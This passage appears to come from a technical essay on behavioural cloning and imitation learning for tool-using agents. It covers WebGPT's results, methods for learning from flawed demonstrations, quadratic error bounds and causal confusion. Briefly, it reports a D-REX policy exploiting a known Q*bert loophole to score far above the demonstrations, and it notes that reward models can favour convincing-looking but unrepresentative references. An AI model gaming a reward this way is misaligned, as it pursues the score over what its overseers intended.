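*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of how well a language model can use tools when it learns from human demonstrations. The researchers gave versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained them to answer questions and cite references. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum.

At each step the model received a written summary that included the question and the visible part of the current page. It replied with one command, such as to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back or quote a passage. It had no other record of earlier steps, so its state was much smaller than the full transcript that later systems use. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the question and the passages it had quoted.

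An ordinary language model wouldn't know the format of these commands, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people using a graphical version of the same browser and trained a model to imitate those demonstrations. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person read two answers written by models and chose the better one. They used about 16,000 of these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores answers to predict which ones people will prefer.

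The best system combined the two kinds of data. The clone answered each question 64 times, browsing separately each time, and the system returned the answer that the reward model scored highest. This is a form of *rejection sampling*, which means generating several attempts and keeping only those that pass a test or score well on a reward model. Nakano and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, training the clone to get higher scores from the same reward model. The table shows how often human judges preferred the first system's answers to the second's, with a tie counting as half.

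| Comparison (largest model, 175 billion parameters) | First preferred |
|---|---|
| Best of 64 against the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best of 64 against the top-voted Reddit answer | 69% |
| Best of 64 against the plain clone | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning against the plain clone | 58% |

The system that scored 56% also used thousands of human judgements about which answers were better, so its result does not show that cloning beat the demonstrators. Nakano and colleagues would not have expected imitation alone to pass 50%, except perhaps by "producing a less noisy policy", which is the same voting effect.

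As a rough estimate from the table, judges would have preferred the plain clone's answers to the demonstrators' about 37% of the time. This estimate relies on the reward model's assumption that preferences add up on a log-odds scale, as chess ratings do. On that scale, best-of-64 was 0.75 above the clone and 0.24 above the demonstrators, so the clone was about 0.51 below the demonstrators.

More demonstrations would have closed this gap slowly. Each doubling of their number raised the clone's score by about 0.13, enough for judges to prefer the new clone 53% of the time. If the trend continued, matching the gain from best-of-64 would take almost six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations. Nakano and colleagues also tuned the clone's temperature and the length of its training. This alone, without new demonstrations, removed much of the advantage that reinforcement learning had first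 seemed to have.

People can often recognise a better answer than they would have written, so comparisons can make a model better than its demonstrators. But comparisons also bring in the judges' weaknesses. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards references that look convincing, even when those references are not a fair sample of the evidence. Picking the best of 64 attempts is also practical only when failed attempts do no harm. WebGPT met this condition because it could search and follow links but could not fill in forms. A shop could use the same method to draft emails, but not to issue refunds, because every attempt would pay out money.

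### Making use of flawed demonstrations

Lowering the temperature relies only on how often each action occurs in the recordings, so it can't correct a mistake that most annotators make. Correcting that mistake requires some other evidence during training of which actions were good, and the main methods get this evidence from different sources.

| Method | Extra information needed | When a common mistake survives |
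|---|---|---|
| Keep only successful trajectories | A test of success | The test accepts it, or everyone makes it |
| Weight annotators by skill | Who recorded what | The skilled annotators make it too |
| Learn a reward from rankings | An order from worse to better, and usually trial runs | The ranking doesn't penalise it |
| Mark wrong steps | A person or model that can judge each step | The judge doesn't recognise it |

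**Keeping successes.** Removing failed trajectories changes the expert that the clone copies. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action in the remaining data is

$$P(a\mid s,\text{success})=\pi_E(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)},$$

so each action gains or loses in proportion to how often it leads to success. Take the state in which 70% of annotators make the same mistake. Suppose they still complete the task 20% of the time after the mistake, because some of them notice and repair it, and 95% of the time after the right action. In the successful recordings, the share of the right action rises from 30% to 67%. It is now the most common action, and lowering the temperature will help instead of hurting.

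Any improvement depends entirely on the test of success, which is crude. It accepts clumsy demonstrations along with good ones, as the robot-arm experiments showed, and discards the good steps of a trajectory that failed at the end. Difficult tasks also become rarer in the training data, because fewer attempts at them succeed. For tool use, a program can often run the test by checking the final state of a database or a set of files.

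**Weighting annotators.** If nobody can test for success, it may still be possible to estimate annotators' skill from the differences between them. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) introduces ILEED, which learns a policy and each annotator's skill together and lets skill vary from state to state. ILEED models low skill as a tendency to act at random, so it can overrate an annotator with a consistent bad habit.

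*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Suppose one annotator acts well 90% of the time and another 10%, and both record the same number of actions. Good actions then appear nine times as often in the first annotator's recordings. The method trains a network to predict who recorded each action, and uses the predictions to sort actions into two groups. The recordings alone aren't enough to tell which group is good, so an expert has to judge a few examples. Pan and colleagues used five, and found that one worked about as well. The method then trains a policy by trial and error to choose actions like those in the good group.

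They tested it on four simulated robots with six artificial demonstrators, whose share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%. On a four-legged robot, the policy earned a reward of 6,085, against 1,428 for ILEED and 1,342 for plain cloning. Another imitation method, which received only the good actions, earned 5,660, so the sorting worked about as well as perfect filtering. When all six demonstrators acted well only 5% to 15% of the time, perfect filtering did better on three of the four robots.

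These results probably make the method look better than it is. Pan and colleagues built each demonstrator by mixing actions from one good and one poor policy, which is the structure their method assumes. Their policy also trained in the simulator, while ILEED and the plain clone learned only from the recordings. Human annotators with the same training may differ too little for such a method to distinguish them.

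**Learning from rankings.** A ranking can reveal what the demonstrators were trying to do, even if none of them did it well. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that learns a reward $\hat r(s)$ for each state from demonstrations ordered from worst to best. It adds up the rewards along two trajectories $i$ and $j$ to get $R_i$ and $R_j$, and adjusts $\hat r$ so that

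$$P(j\text{ ranks above }i)=\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

is high whenever $j$ really does rank above $i$. WebGPT's reward model uses the same formula to compare answers. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that earns as much of the learned reward as possible, which may be far more than any demonstration earned.

With 12 ranked demonstrations per game, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero it scored 0, compared with 13,235. The demonstrations came from partly trained programs and were ranked by their true scores. When crowd workers ranked videos of the games instead, they put between 63% and 88% of pairs in the right order. With those rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. When it learned from recordings of human novices, it beat the best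 recording in three of five games.

A follow-up by Brown and colleagues, called D-REX, needs no ranking from people. It clones the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that noisier rollouts are worse. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, including two simulated robots. Brown and colleagues also prove when a learned reward is certain to lead to a policy better than the demonstrations:

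$$J(\text{best})-J(\text{demonstrations})\;>\;\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the expert gap. On the right, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how differently the trained policy and the best policy behave. The guarantee therefore applies only when the expert's room for improvement outweighs these errors, and a near-optimal expert has almost no room to improve.

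*TROFI* (2025) requires less than earlier ranking methods. It applies T-REX's formula to existing recordings, without trial runs, and needs only some of them ranked. D-REX's use of noise would probably work badly for tool use, because most random tool calls are malformed. The rankings would mainly teach a model to tell valid calls from invalid ones, which it can learn from ordinary demonstrations.

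**Marking wrong steps.** Judging each step makes it possible to keep the useful parts of a flawed recording. If $m_t$ is 0 for a wrong step and 1 for any other, the loss on a demonstration becomes

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The wrong step stays in the transcript, so later states still contain its consequences. If an annotator refunds €180 by mistake, notices the error and reverses it, the clone learns to reverse the wrong refund without learning to make it.

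In OpenCUA, the collection of human computer-use recordings described earlier, the language model that checks the steps (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also explains why a step was wrong. It uses these explanations to write the reasoning for later steps, so the training data contains passages in which the agent notices an earlier mistake and plans a correction. The human recordings provide the actions, but much of the extra information comes from the stronger model.

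Wang and colleagues measured the effect on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software. A model trained on about 27,000 recordings without written reasoning completed 4.4% of the tasks. A model trained on about 17,000 recordings with short reasoning completed 11.5%, and longer reasoning that included reflections on mistakes raised this to 15.3%. They attribute the last improvement to better self-correction, but the longer reasoning also contained more planning and memory, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of explaining mistakes.

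Their largest model, with 72 billion parameters, reached 45.0% on a corrected version of the benchmark. It had also trained on 8,000 trajectories generated by other models, so the result doesn't come from human recordings alone. Given three attempts at each task, it solved 53.2% of them at least once. As with WebGPT, a good way of choosing between attempts would have improved the clone's score without further demonstrations.

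Comparing screenshots before and after a step will miss some errors. An agent might copy the wrong figure from a spreadsheet and fail only when it submits a form many steps later. *CUADebug* (2026), in which human experts located the root cause of each of 204 failed OSWorld runs, points out that the earliest root-cause error can come well before the visible failure. A judge that sees the whole trajectory is more likely to find that error.

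### When the learner is less capable than the expert

All these methods assume that the clone can act as a good expert does. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against mimicry* that copying is a poor goal for a learner that lacks some of the expert's abilities. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds, succeeding in 95% of attempts and knocking the blocks over in the rest. A robot can't move that fast, but it can stack the blocks in ten seconds, and it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot matches the person most closely if it knocks the blocks over every time.

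Log loss leads to the same result if the robot chooses between whole ways of doing the task. The loss is

$$-0.95\log p_{\text{fast}}-0.05\log p_{\text{fail}},$$

and slow success doesn't appear in it, because the person never stacked the blocks slowly. If the robot can manage fast success only with some tiny probability, the loss is lowest when all the remaining probability goes to failure. Any probability given to slow success is wasted.

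A real clone predicts one action at a time, so it wouldn't choose failure this directly, but a similar problem can arise. Suppose experienced annotators read a complicated warranty and decide at once whether it covers a fault. A weaker model can't tell from a single reading which decision is right. It might find out by looking up one clause at a time, but the demonstrations don't show this because the annotators didn't need to do it. The model therefore learns to approve and refuse claims about as often as the annotators did, without being able to tell which claims the warranty covers. Demonstrations by a less skilled annotator who checked each clause might train it better.

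A reply in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* objects that a good enough predictor will learn every human behaviour it is able to learn. On this view, the robot that always fails has had too little data or a poor learning method. The objection is fair when more training would give the learner the missing ability, but it doesn't apply to a robot whose motors are too slow or a model that is too small to judge the warranty in one reading.

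Christiano's response is to fall back on maximisation. The learner could infer what the person was trying to achieve and pursue it in its own way, or choose actions that a human rater would score highly. Either approach would let the robot stack the blocks slowly, but would give up the main safety advantage of copying, which is that a faithful copy does nothing its user wouldn't do. In a small example of this risk, D-REX's policy exploited a known loophole in the game Q*bert to score more than 22,000 points, compared with 850 for the best demonstration.

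## Why do small errors grow once the clone leaves the demonstrated states?

The imitation gap between an expert and its clone can be large even when the clone predicts the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer in a racing video game from images of the screen and the steering angles a person chose. Its errors on new recordings were close to its errors on the training data, so it had not just memorised the examples. It still failed three or four times per lap when it drove alone, and adding more training data did not fix this.

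Like ALVINN's, these recordings mostly showed the middle of the road, so each small steering error moved the car to a view that was rare in training, where another error was more likely. An agent in the shop has the same problem, but a program that labels photographs doesn't, because a wrong label has no effect on the next photograph.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage such errors can do. Their proof uses costs instead of rewards, so from here on $J(\pi)$ is the average total cost of a task, and lower is better. Each step costs between 0 and 1. In the shop, a step might cost 1 if it does harm or wastes time, and 0 if it moves the task forward.

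Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state. The clone's error rate, $\epsilon$, is the probability that it would choose a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits, averaged over the steps of a task.

1. The clone starts where the expert starts, and stays on the expert's path for as long as it chooses the expert's actions.
2. If $\epsilon_t$ is the error rate at step $t$, the chance that the clone first leaves the path at that step is at most $\epsilon_t$. The chance that it has left by any given step is therefore at most $\epsilon_1+\ldots+\epsilon_T=T\epsilon$.
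3. Off the path the clone might do anything, because the training data contains no examples from there. In the worst case, each remaining step costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert, and there are at most $T$ such steps.
4. A chance of at most $T\epsilon$ multiplied by a loss of at most $T$ gives

$$J(\text{clone})\;\le\;J(\text{expert})+T^2\epsilon.$$

Doubling the length of a task quadruples the bound, because the clone has twice as many chances to leave the demonstrated states and up to twice as many steps afterwards on which it can make further errors. The total loss over $T$ steps can't exceed $T$, so the bound is informative only while $T\epsilon$ is below 1. If the error rate $\epsilon$ is 1%, this limits it to tasks of fewer than 100 steps.

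Bagnell suggests treating $T$ as how long one mistake can have effects, which may be shorter than the whole job. If the shop's agent starts a fresh transcript for each customer and an error with one customer doesn't affect the next, $T$ is the length of one conversation.

A three-state example by Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, comes very close to the bound. The expert's first action leads to a good state, where the expert stays and earns a reward of 1 at every later step. The clone copies this exactly except at the first step, where it takes a wrong action with probability $T\epsilon$. The wrong action leads to a bad state that pays nothing, and the clone stays there until the end. Its average error rate in the expert's states is only $\epsilon$, because it errs at just one step out of $T$. On average it loses

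$$T\epsilon\times(T-1)=\epsilon\,T(T-1).$$

The expert never visits the bad state, so the recordings contain no example of what to do there.

Such examples show how badly a policy with a low error rate can perform, without showing that cloning would produce that policy. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that cloning needs only one demonstration to match the expert exactly on the example that Ross and Bagnell used. The same is true of Janson's example, because one demonstration shows the right action in both states the expert visits. Other analyses prove slower growth under additional assumptions.

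### From 30 steps to 60

Janson's clone makes all its errors at the start, when it has the most to lose. A steadier error rate does less damage. Suppose the shop's clone has a longer job, such as refunding everyone who bought a mug from a faulty batch, and has a 1% chance of leaving the expert's path at each step. If it never finds its way back, the average number of steps it spends off the path is

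$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}\,(T-t+1).$$

Each term is the chance that the first error comes at step $t$, multiplied by the number of steps from there to the end. Rajaraman and colleagues use this sum to explain why the loss grows quadratically. The table compares the sum with the bound and with the loss for a clone that returns to the path immediately after each error.

| Average steps lost, with $\epsilon=0.01$ | $T=30$ | $T=60$ |
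|---|---|---|
| The bound, $T^2\epsilon$ | 9 | 36 |
| Janson's example | 8.7 | 35.4 |
| Steady 1% error rate, no recovery | 4.2 | 15.2 |
| Steady 1% error rate, immediate recovery | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Doubling the length of the task multiplies the loss by 3.6 without recovery and by 2 with immediate recovery. The clones in the last three rows all have the same 1% error rate in the expert's states, so they would score the same on a test that uses recorded demonstrations.

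A clone can also recover by accident. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The paper's formula corresponds to a case in which one error makes all later predictions wrong until a second error cancels it. With the same 1% error rate, the formula gives 3.9 mistakes over 30 steps and 12.8 over 60, only slightly fewer than with no recovery.

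### What $(1-\epsilon)^T$ measures

The earlier estimate of annotators' slips used a common formula for the chance of a run with no errors, $(1-\epsilon)^T$. At a 1% error rate, this gives 74% for 30 steps and 55% for 60. One error doesn't make another more likely in this calculation, though people often describe the result as errors compounding. The formula also doesn't distinguish a run that goes wrong at its last step from one that goes wrong at its first, although the second may waste the whole task. The quadratic bound instead limits the average total loss over a run.

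The formula predicts the success rate only if errors are independent and every error is fatal. Suppose all the errors occur in one task out of ten, where the clone has a 10% chance of error at each step. The average error rate is still 1%, but about 90% of 30-step runs contain no errors, instead of 74%. If errors are instead independent but the clone repairs half of them, about 86% of 30-step runs succeed.

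The growth in measured loss also depends on how the test scores a task. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) considers tasks where the policy receives a single pass or fail at the end. A run that leaves the path then loses 1 in total instead of 1 at every remaining step. Irpan and colleagues rework Ross and Bagnell's proof for this case and find that the failure rate is at most $T\epsilon$, which is 30% for 30 steps and 60% for 60. A pass-or-fail test would therefore miss much of the damage in the shop, because a clone that refunds one wrong customer gets the same fail as a clone that goes on to refund 20 more.

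### Recoverability

Ross and colleagues measure how easily mistakes in a task can be repaired with a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the clone requests a refund with a wrong order number and gets an error message, the expert can repeat the call correctly, and the mistake adds only about one step. If the clone deletes the only list of affected customers, even the expert may be unable to finish, and $u$ could be close to $T$.

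Let $\epsilon'$ be the clone's error rate in the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\text{clone})\;\le\;J(\text{expert})+uT\epsilon'.$$

The proof replaces the expert with the clone one step at a time. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy that follows the clone for the first $t$ steps and the expert after that. Then $\pi_0$ is the expert and $\pi_T$ is the clone, and the difference between them is a sum in which all the intermediate terms cancel:

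$$J(\pi_T)-J(\pi_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_t)-J(\pi_{t-1})\big].$$

In each bracket, both policies follow the clone until step $t$, so they reach the same states equally often. Both follow the expert after step $t$, so they can differ only in how they choose the action at step $t$. If the clone and the expert choose the same action, that step adds nothing to the bracket. Otherwise it adds at most $u$. The clone disagrees with the expert $T\epsilon'$ times on average, so the sum is at most $uT\epsilon'$.

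If $u$ and $\epsilon'$ stay the same as tasks get longer, the loss grows only in proportion to $T$. Ross and colleagues note that $u$ stays small if the expert can return to familiar states within a few steps. But $\epsilon'$ can be much larger than $\epsilon$. The clone that never recovers has a 1% error rate in the expert's states. If every step off the path counts as an error, its rate in its own states is 14% over 30 steps and 25% over 60. With $u=1$, the losses are again 4.2 and 15.2. A task that allows quick recovery therefore helps only if the clone has learned to recover as the expert could.

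Estimating $\epsilon'$ directly requires running the clone and finding out what the expert would have done in the states the clone reached. DAgger, a training method that Ross and colleagues introduce in the same paper, collects this information.

Recordings alone can limit $\epsilon'$ if the expert sometimes visits the states that the clone's errors lead to. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, consider a clone that visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does. Its error rate in its own states is then at most $C\epsilon$, so its extra cost is at most $CuT\epsilon$. With $C=10$, $u=1$ and a 1% error rate, the extra cost is at most 3 over 30 steps and 6 over 60, compared with 9 and 36 under the quadratic bound. If the clone reaches a state that the expert never visits, no finite $C$ exists and only the quadratic bound applies.

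### Why more recordings may not help

More demonstrations help as long as they lower $\epsilon$. If the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, enough data can bring $\epsilon$ down to zero, and the clone then stays within the demonstrated states. Spencer and colleagues found that several widely used imitation learning benchmarks fall into this easy case, and that plain cloning does very well on them. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that cloning will work on harder tasks.

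On other tasks, $\epsilon$ stops falling before it reaches zero because the model is too limited or lacks information the expert had. The clone will then keep leaving the demonstrated states, however many demonstrations it is trained on. More recordings of refunds that went smoothly don't show what to do after an error message. If annotators enter a wrong order number in one conversation out of 1,000, then 10,000 recordings contain only about ten examples of how to fix the mistake.

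*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that this difference can be large. In a task constructed for the proof, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows in proportion to the number of states from which the expert would have to recover. A learner that uses demonstrations and also asks the expert about particular states needs at most three answers, and the total expert effort doesn't depend on the number of recoverable states. The proof doesn't show how common such tasks are.

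Cloning works much better on some practical tasks. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, trained models to assign patients to physicians as the patients arrived, using optimisation programs as the experts. Correcting the learner in the states it reached itself helped mainly when the expert had full information about the future, which the learner lacked. When the expert had no such advantage, cloning from recordings already worked well. In that experiment, hidden information seems to have done more harm than the shift in states caused by the learner's own actions.

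### Causal confusion

A clone can also fail through *causal confusion*, which means relying on a cue in the state that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One clone sees the road and the dashboard, and another sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

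A rule with a low error rate can still fail seriously. Suppose a recording has 1,000 video frames and the driver brakes during a single stretch of 50. The rule "brake if the brake light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and in the first frame after braking, when it is still on. Its error rate is 0.2%, but a car that follows it will never start to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins.

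The shop could have a similar problem. Suppose annotators decide from a customer's photograph that an item is broken, add a "refund" tag to the conversation, and issue the refund. A clone could learn to issue a refund whenever the tag is present and mostly ignore the photograph. If it adds the tag to the wrong conversation, it will refund that customer.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the state in five simulated tasks. In the Atari games, they displayed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. Clones without this information approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while clones with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the clone given the number predicted unseen demonstrations better than the other clone but played worse.

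They also cite an experiment by Wang, Devin and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A clone that saw where its car had recently been predicted the recorded driving better than one without this history. When each clone drove by itself, the one with history averaged 6.5 collisions and the other 3.4, though the results varied widely.

The misleading cue is often the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A related fault is inertia, in which a clone learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

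In some designs, extra data doesn't remove the shortcut. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) add a small network to a large, finished robot model. A human operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the network learns the difference between the operator's action and the model's. If the network also receives the model's action as an input, it can learn the operator's whole action from scratch and subtract the model's action to get the difference. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the difference and learning the whole action then have matching solutions on any dataset. They don't give the network the model's action, because it would end up replacing the model instead of correcting it.

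### Telling the two faults apart

Spencer and colleagues argue that the brake-light failure comes from too little data or too limited a model, rather than from causation. The camera shows both the light and the road, so nothing relevant is hidden, and a flexible enough model with unlimited and sufficiently varied data would learn to ignore the light. Policy-induced shift makes the failure worse. For example, once the clone brakes by mistake, the light comes on and it keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden cause would mislead a clone even with unlimited data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that makes the driver brake as such a cause, which fits the example only if the camera doesn't show the hazard.

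The two explanations overlap because a misleading cue does most of its harm once the clone's own actions start to control that cue. They are still worth distinguishing because they can require different repairs. A clone that fails in unfamiliar states needs to learn what to do there, while one that follows a misleading cue may only need to have the cue removed from its input. Three checks can help identify which fault is present.

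- **Find the first mistake.** If it occurs in a state like those in the recordings, policy-induced shift can't have caused it, because the clone hasn't yet left the path. The brake-light clone fails in the first frame of braking, and every recording of braking contains such a frame. It is worth measuring the error rate separately at moments when the expert changes what they are doing, because the average over all moments can hide these failures.
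- **Change only the cue.** Take a recorded state, switch off the light or delete the refund tag, and see whether the clone's action changes. If the expert would still do the same thing, the clone is relying on the wrong cue.
- **Retrain without the cue.** If the new clone predicts recordings less well but performs better alone, the cue was doing harm. Hiding information would not normally teach a clone how to act in unfamiliar states.

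An expert can repair both faults by correcting the clone in the states it reaches, so we can't tell from an improvement which fault was present.

De Haan and colleagues automated the search for misleading cues. They trained one network that could work with any subset of the cues, tried different subsets in the simulator, and favoured those that earned the most reward. In two of the simpler tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to find the correct subset. The method depends on being able to separate the cues, and the results got worse when they mathematically mixed the cues in one task.

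A transcript is easier to edit than a camera image, because a developer can delete one line and leave the rest unchanged. But the same line can be both misleading and useful. The earlier calls in the transcript show which customers the shop's clone has already refunded, so hiding those calls to stop the clone from copying itself could make it refund someone twice.

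## Is the growth of error unavoidable when only recordings are available?

The quadratic bound takes the clone's error rate as given. It doesn't show what error rate cloning will reach with a given number of recordings, or whether that rate depends on the length of the task. Foster and colleagues analysed the whole process from recordings to clone, and found conditions under which the length of the task makes no difference. Three later papers each drop one of those conditions, and in each case error again grows to some extent with the length of the task.

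### Conditions under which length makes no difference

Foster and colleagues count rewards instead of costs, so from here on $J(\pi)$ is again the average total reward, and higher is better. Their main result rests on five assumptions:

- Training minimises log loss.
- The model can represent the expert's policy exactly. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies the model could become, the expert's policy is one of them.
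- The same parameters choose the action at every step, so $\Pi$ doesn't get larger as tasks get longer.
- The total reward for a task lies between 0 and some number $R$.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same state.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, a clone trained on $n$ demonstrations then satisfies

$$J(\text{expert})-J(\text{clone})\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

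where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The horizon $T$ does not appear.

Suppose the shop's reward is 1 for a correctly resolved request and 0 otherwise, so $R=1$. The shop has 1,000 recordings and 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the annotators' own. With 95% confidence, the clone's success rate is at most 8.5 percentage points below the annotators', whether requests take 3 steps or 300.

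Training a real language model could produce any of vastly more than 1,000 policies. For a simple family of policies with $d$ adjustable numbers, $\log|\Pi|$ is roughly $d$, and in a large language model $d$ is in the billions. The formula therefore doesn't help predict how many recordings a real system needs, but it does show which quantities the answer depends on.

### Why the factor of T disappears

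The older argument first estimates the error rate per step, $\epsilon$, which cloning can bring down to about $\log|\Pi|/n$, and then multiplies $\epsilon$ by $T$ to bound the chance that a run contains an error. Neither step can be tightened on its own, but under the assumptions above their worst cases don't occur together. The error rate is as high as $\log|\Pi|/n$ only when errors are concentrated in a few runs, for example when the clone gets every step wrong in 1% of runs and no steps wrong in the rest. The chance that a run contains an error is then 1%, so multiplying by $T$ overstates it. The multiplication is accurate only when the errors fall in different runs.

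Foster and colleagues avoid this waste by treating a whole trajectory as one object. The probability that a policy $\pi$ produces the trajectory $\tau$ is

$$P_\pi(\tau)=P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The factors that describe the world are the same for every policy. The candidate with the lowest log loss is therefore the one that gives the complete recordings the highest probability. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and a standard theorem limits its error:

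$$D_H^2=\sum_\tau\Big(\sqrt{P_{\text{clone}}(\tau)}-\sqrt{P_{\text{expert}}(\tau)}\Big)^2\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The quantity on the left is the squared *Hellinger distance*. It is 0 when each trajectory occurs with the same probability under both policies, and 2 when the policies have no trajectories in common. Each sample is a complete trajectory, so trajectory length doesn't appear in the bound.

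The remaining step converts this distance into lost reward. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the clone and the expert would disagree at least once during a run. This chance is the same whichever of them is acting. In a run without disagreement, both choose the same actions, so the run's probability is the product of the world's probabilities and both policies' probabilities, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Measuring the error on the expert's recordings therefore also measures it on the clone's own runs. The older argument picked up an extra factor of $T$ at this step.

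A run with a disagreement loses at most $R$, so the average loss is at most $R\rho$. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, then $\rho\le 4D_H^2$, so the average loss is at most $4RD_H^2$.

Janson's three-state example is consistent with this. The clone in that example takes a wrong first action with probability $T\epsilon$ and loses about $T^2\epsilon$. Under the assumptions above, $n$ recordings reduce the product $T\epsilon$ to about $\log|\Pi|/n$, so $\epsilon$ has to shrink as tasks get longer.

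### Frequent rewards and inconsistent experts

Cloning can still need more recordings as $T$ grows in less favourable versions of the problem. The table shows how many it needs, in the worst case, to stay within a fixed distance of the expert's reward.

| | One reward for the whole task ($R=1$) | A reward at every step ($R=T$) |
|---|---|---|
| Same parameters at every step, consistent expert | No growth with $T$ | Grows like $T$ |
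| Separate parameters for each step, consistent expert | Grows like $T$ | Grows like $T^2$ |
| Same parameters at every step, expert who varies | No growth with $T$ | Grows like $T^2$ |

If each step had its own parameters, the model would learn nothing about the second step from recordings of the first. It would have $T$ separate things to learn, and $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $T$. Earlier proofs that error must grow quadratically when only recordings are available concern policies of this kind, so they don't conflict with the new result.

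An expert who varies makes learning slower. The leading term in the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

so halving the gap takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's varying choices affect the reward, and it is never more than $R^2$. Annotators who look up an order in two equally good ways add nothing to it, while annotators who sometimes refund the wrong amount do.

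If the policy uses the same parameters at every step, a learner that can also ask the expert about states it reached itself does no better in the worst case than one that only has recordings. Foster and colleagues prove this with a task that has two states and two candidate policies. Even when any wrong action can be repaired in one step, the loss is still at least some constant times $T/n$.

Asking the expert can still help a lot on particular tasks. In one two-step example, the expert's first action is very complicated to imitate, but correcting a wrong first action is easy. A learner that can ask what to do after its own first action needs only a few episodes, while a learner with only recordings needs more as the first action gets more complex. The result therefore rules out a general advantage for asking, at least under these assumptions, but asking may still help in a given application.

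### Tests on a walking robot and an Atari game

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and on the Atari game Beamrider. The experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each clone started from random parameters but had the same architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert earned about 1 at every horizon.

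For a given number of recordings, the loss in Walker2d was about the same at every horizon. In Beamrider it was slightly smaller at longer horizons, perhaps because a longer recording contains more examples of the same skill.

The loss did grow with length in a third test, in which small language models had to close sequences of brackets in the right order. In a longer sequence, the model must track more open brackets, so the expert's policy becomes more complicated. To check this explanation, the researchers roughly measured complexity by the size of the expert network's weights and found that it increased with sequence length. The pattern was the same but milder in a car-racing task.

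These tests support the theory in settings designed to satisfy its assumptions. The bracket task is probably more like most work with tools, because a 200-step job usually involves more than a 20-step job repeated ten times. Foster and colleagues expect cloning to be unstable in some practical settings, and consider the usual theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain when this happens.

### When the model cannot represent the expert

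*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the expert's policy is among the candidates. When the policy is not among them, the problem is called *misspecification*. It can arise when a small model copies a large one, or when the expert uses information that the model doesn't receive. The clone can then be no better than the best candidate, and training with log loss may select a much worse one. This becomes more likely as tasks get longer.

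An invented example shows how. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, and that training has to choose between two candidates:

- Candidate A matches the annotators exactly in ordinary conversations. In unusual ones, it gives each recorded action a probability of only 1%.
- Candidate B handles the unusual conversations perfectly. In ordinary ones, it gives the correct refund decision a probability of 70% and is otherwise perfect.

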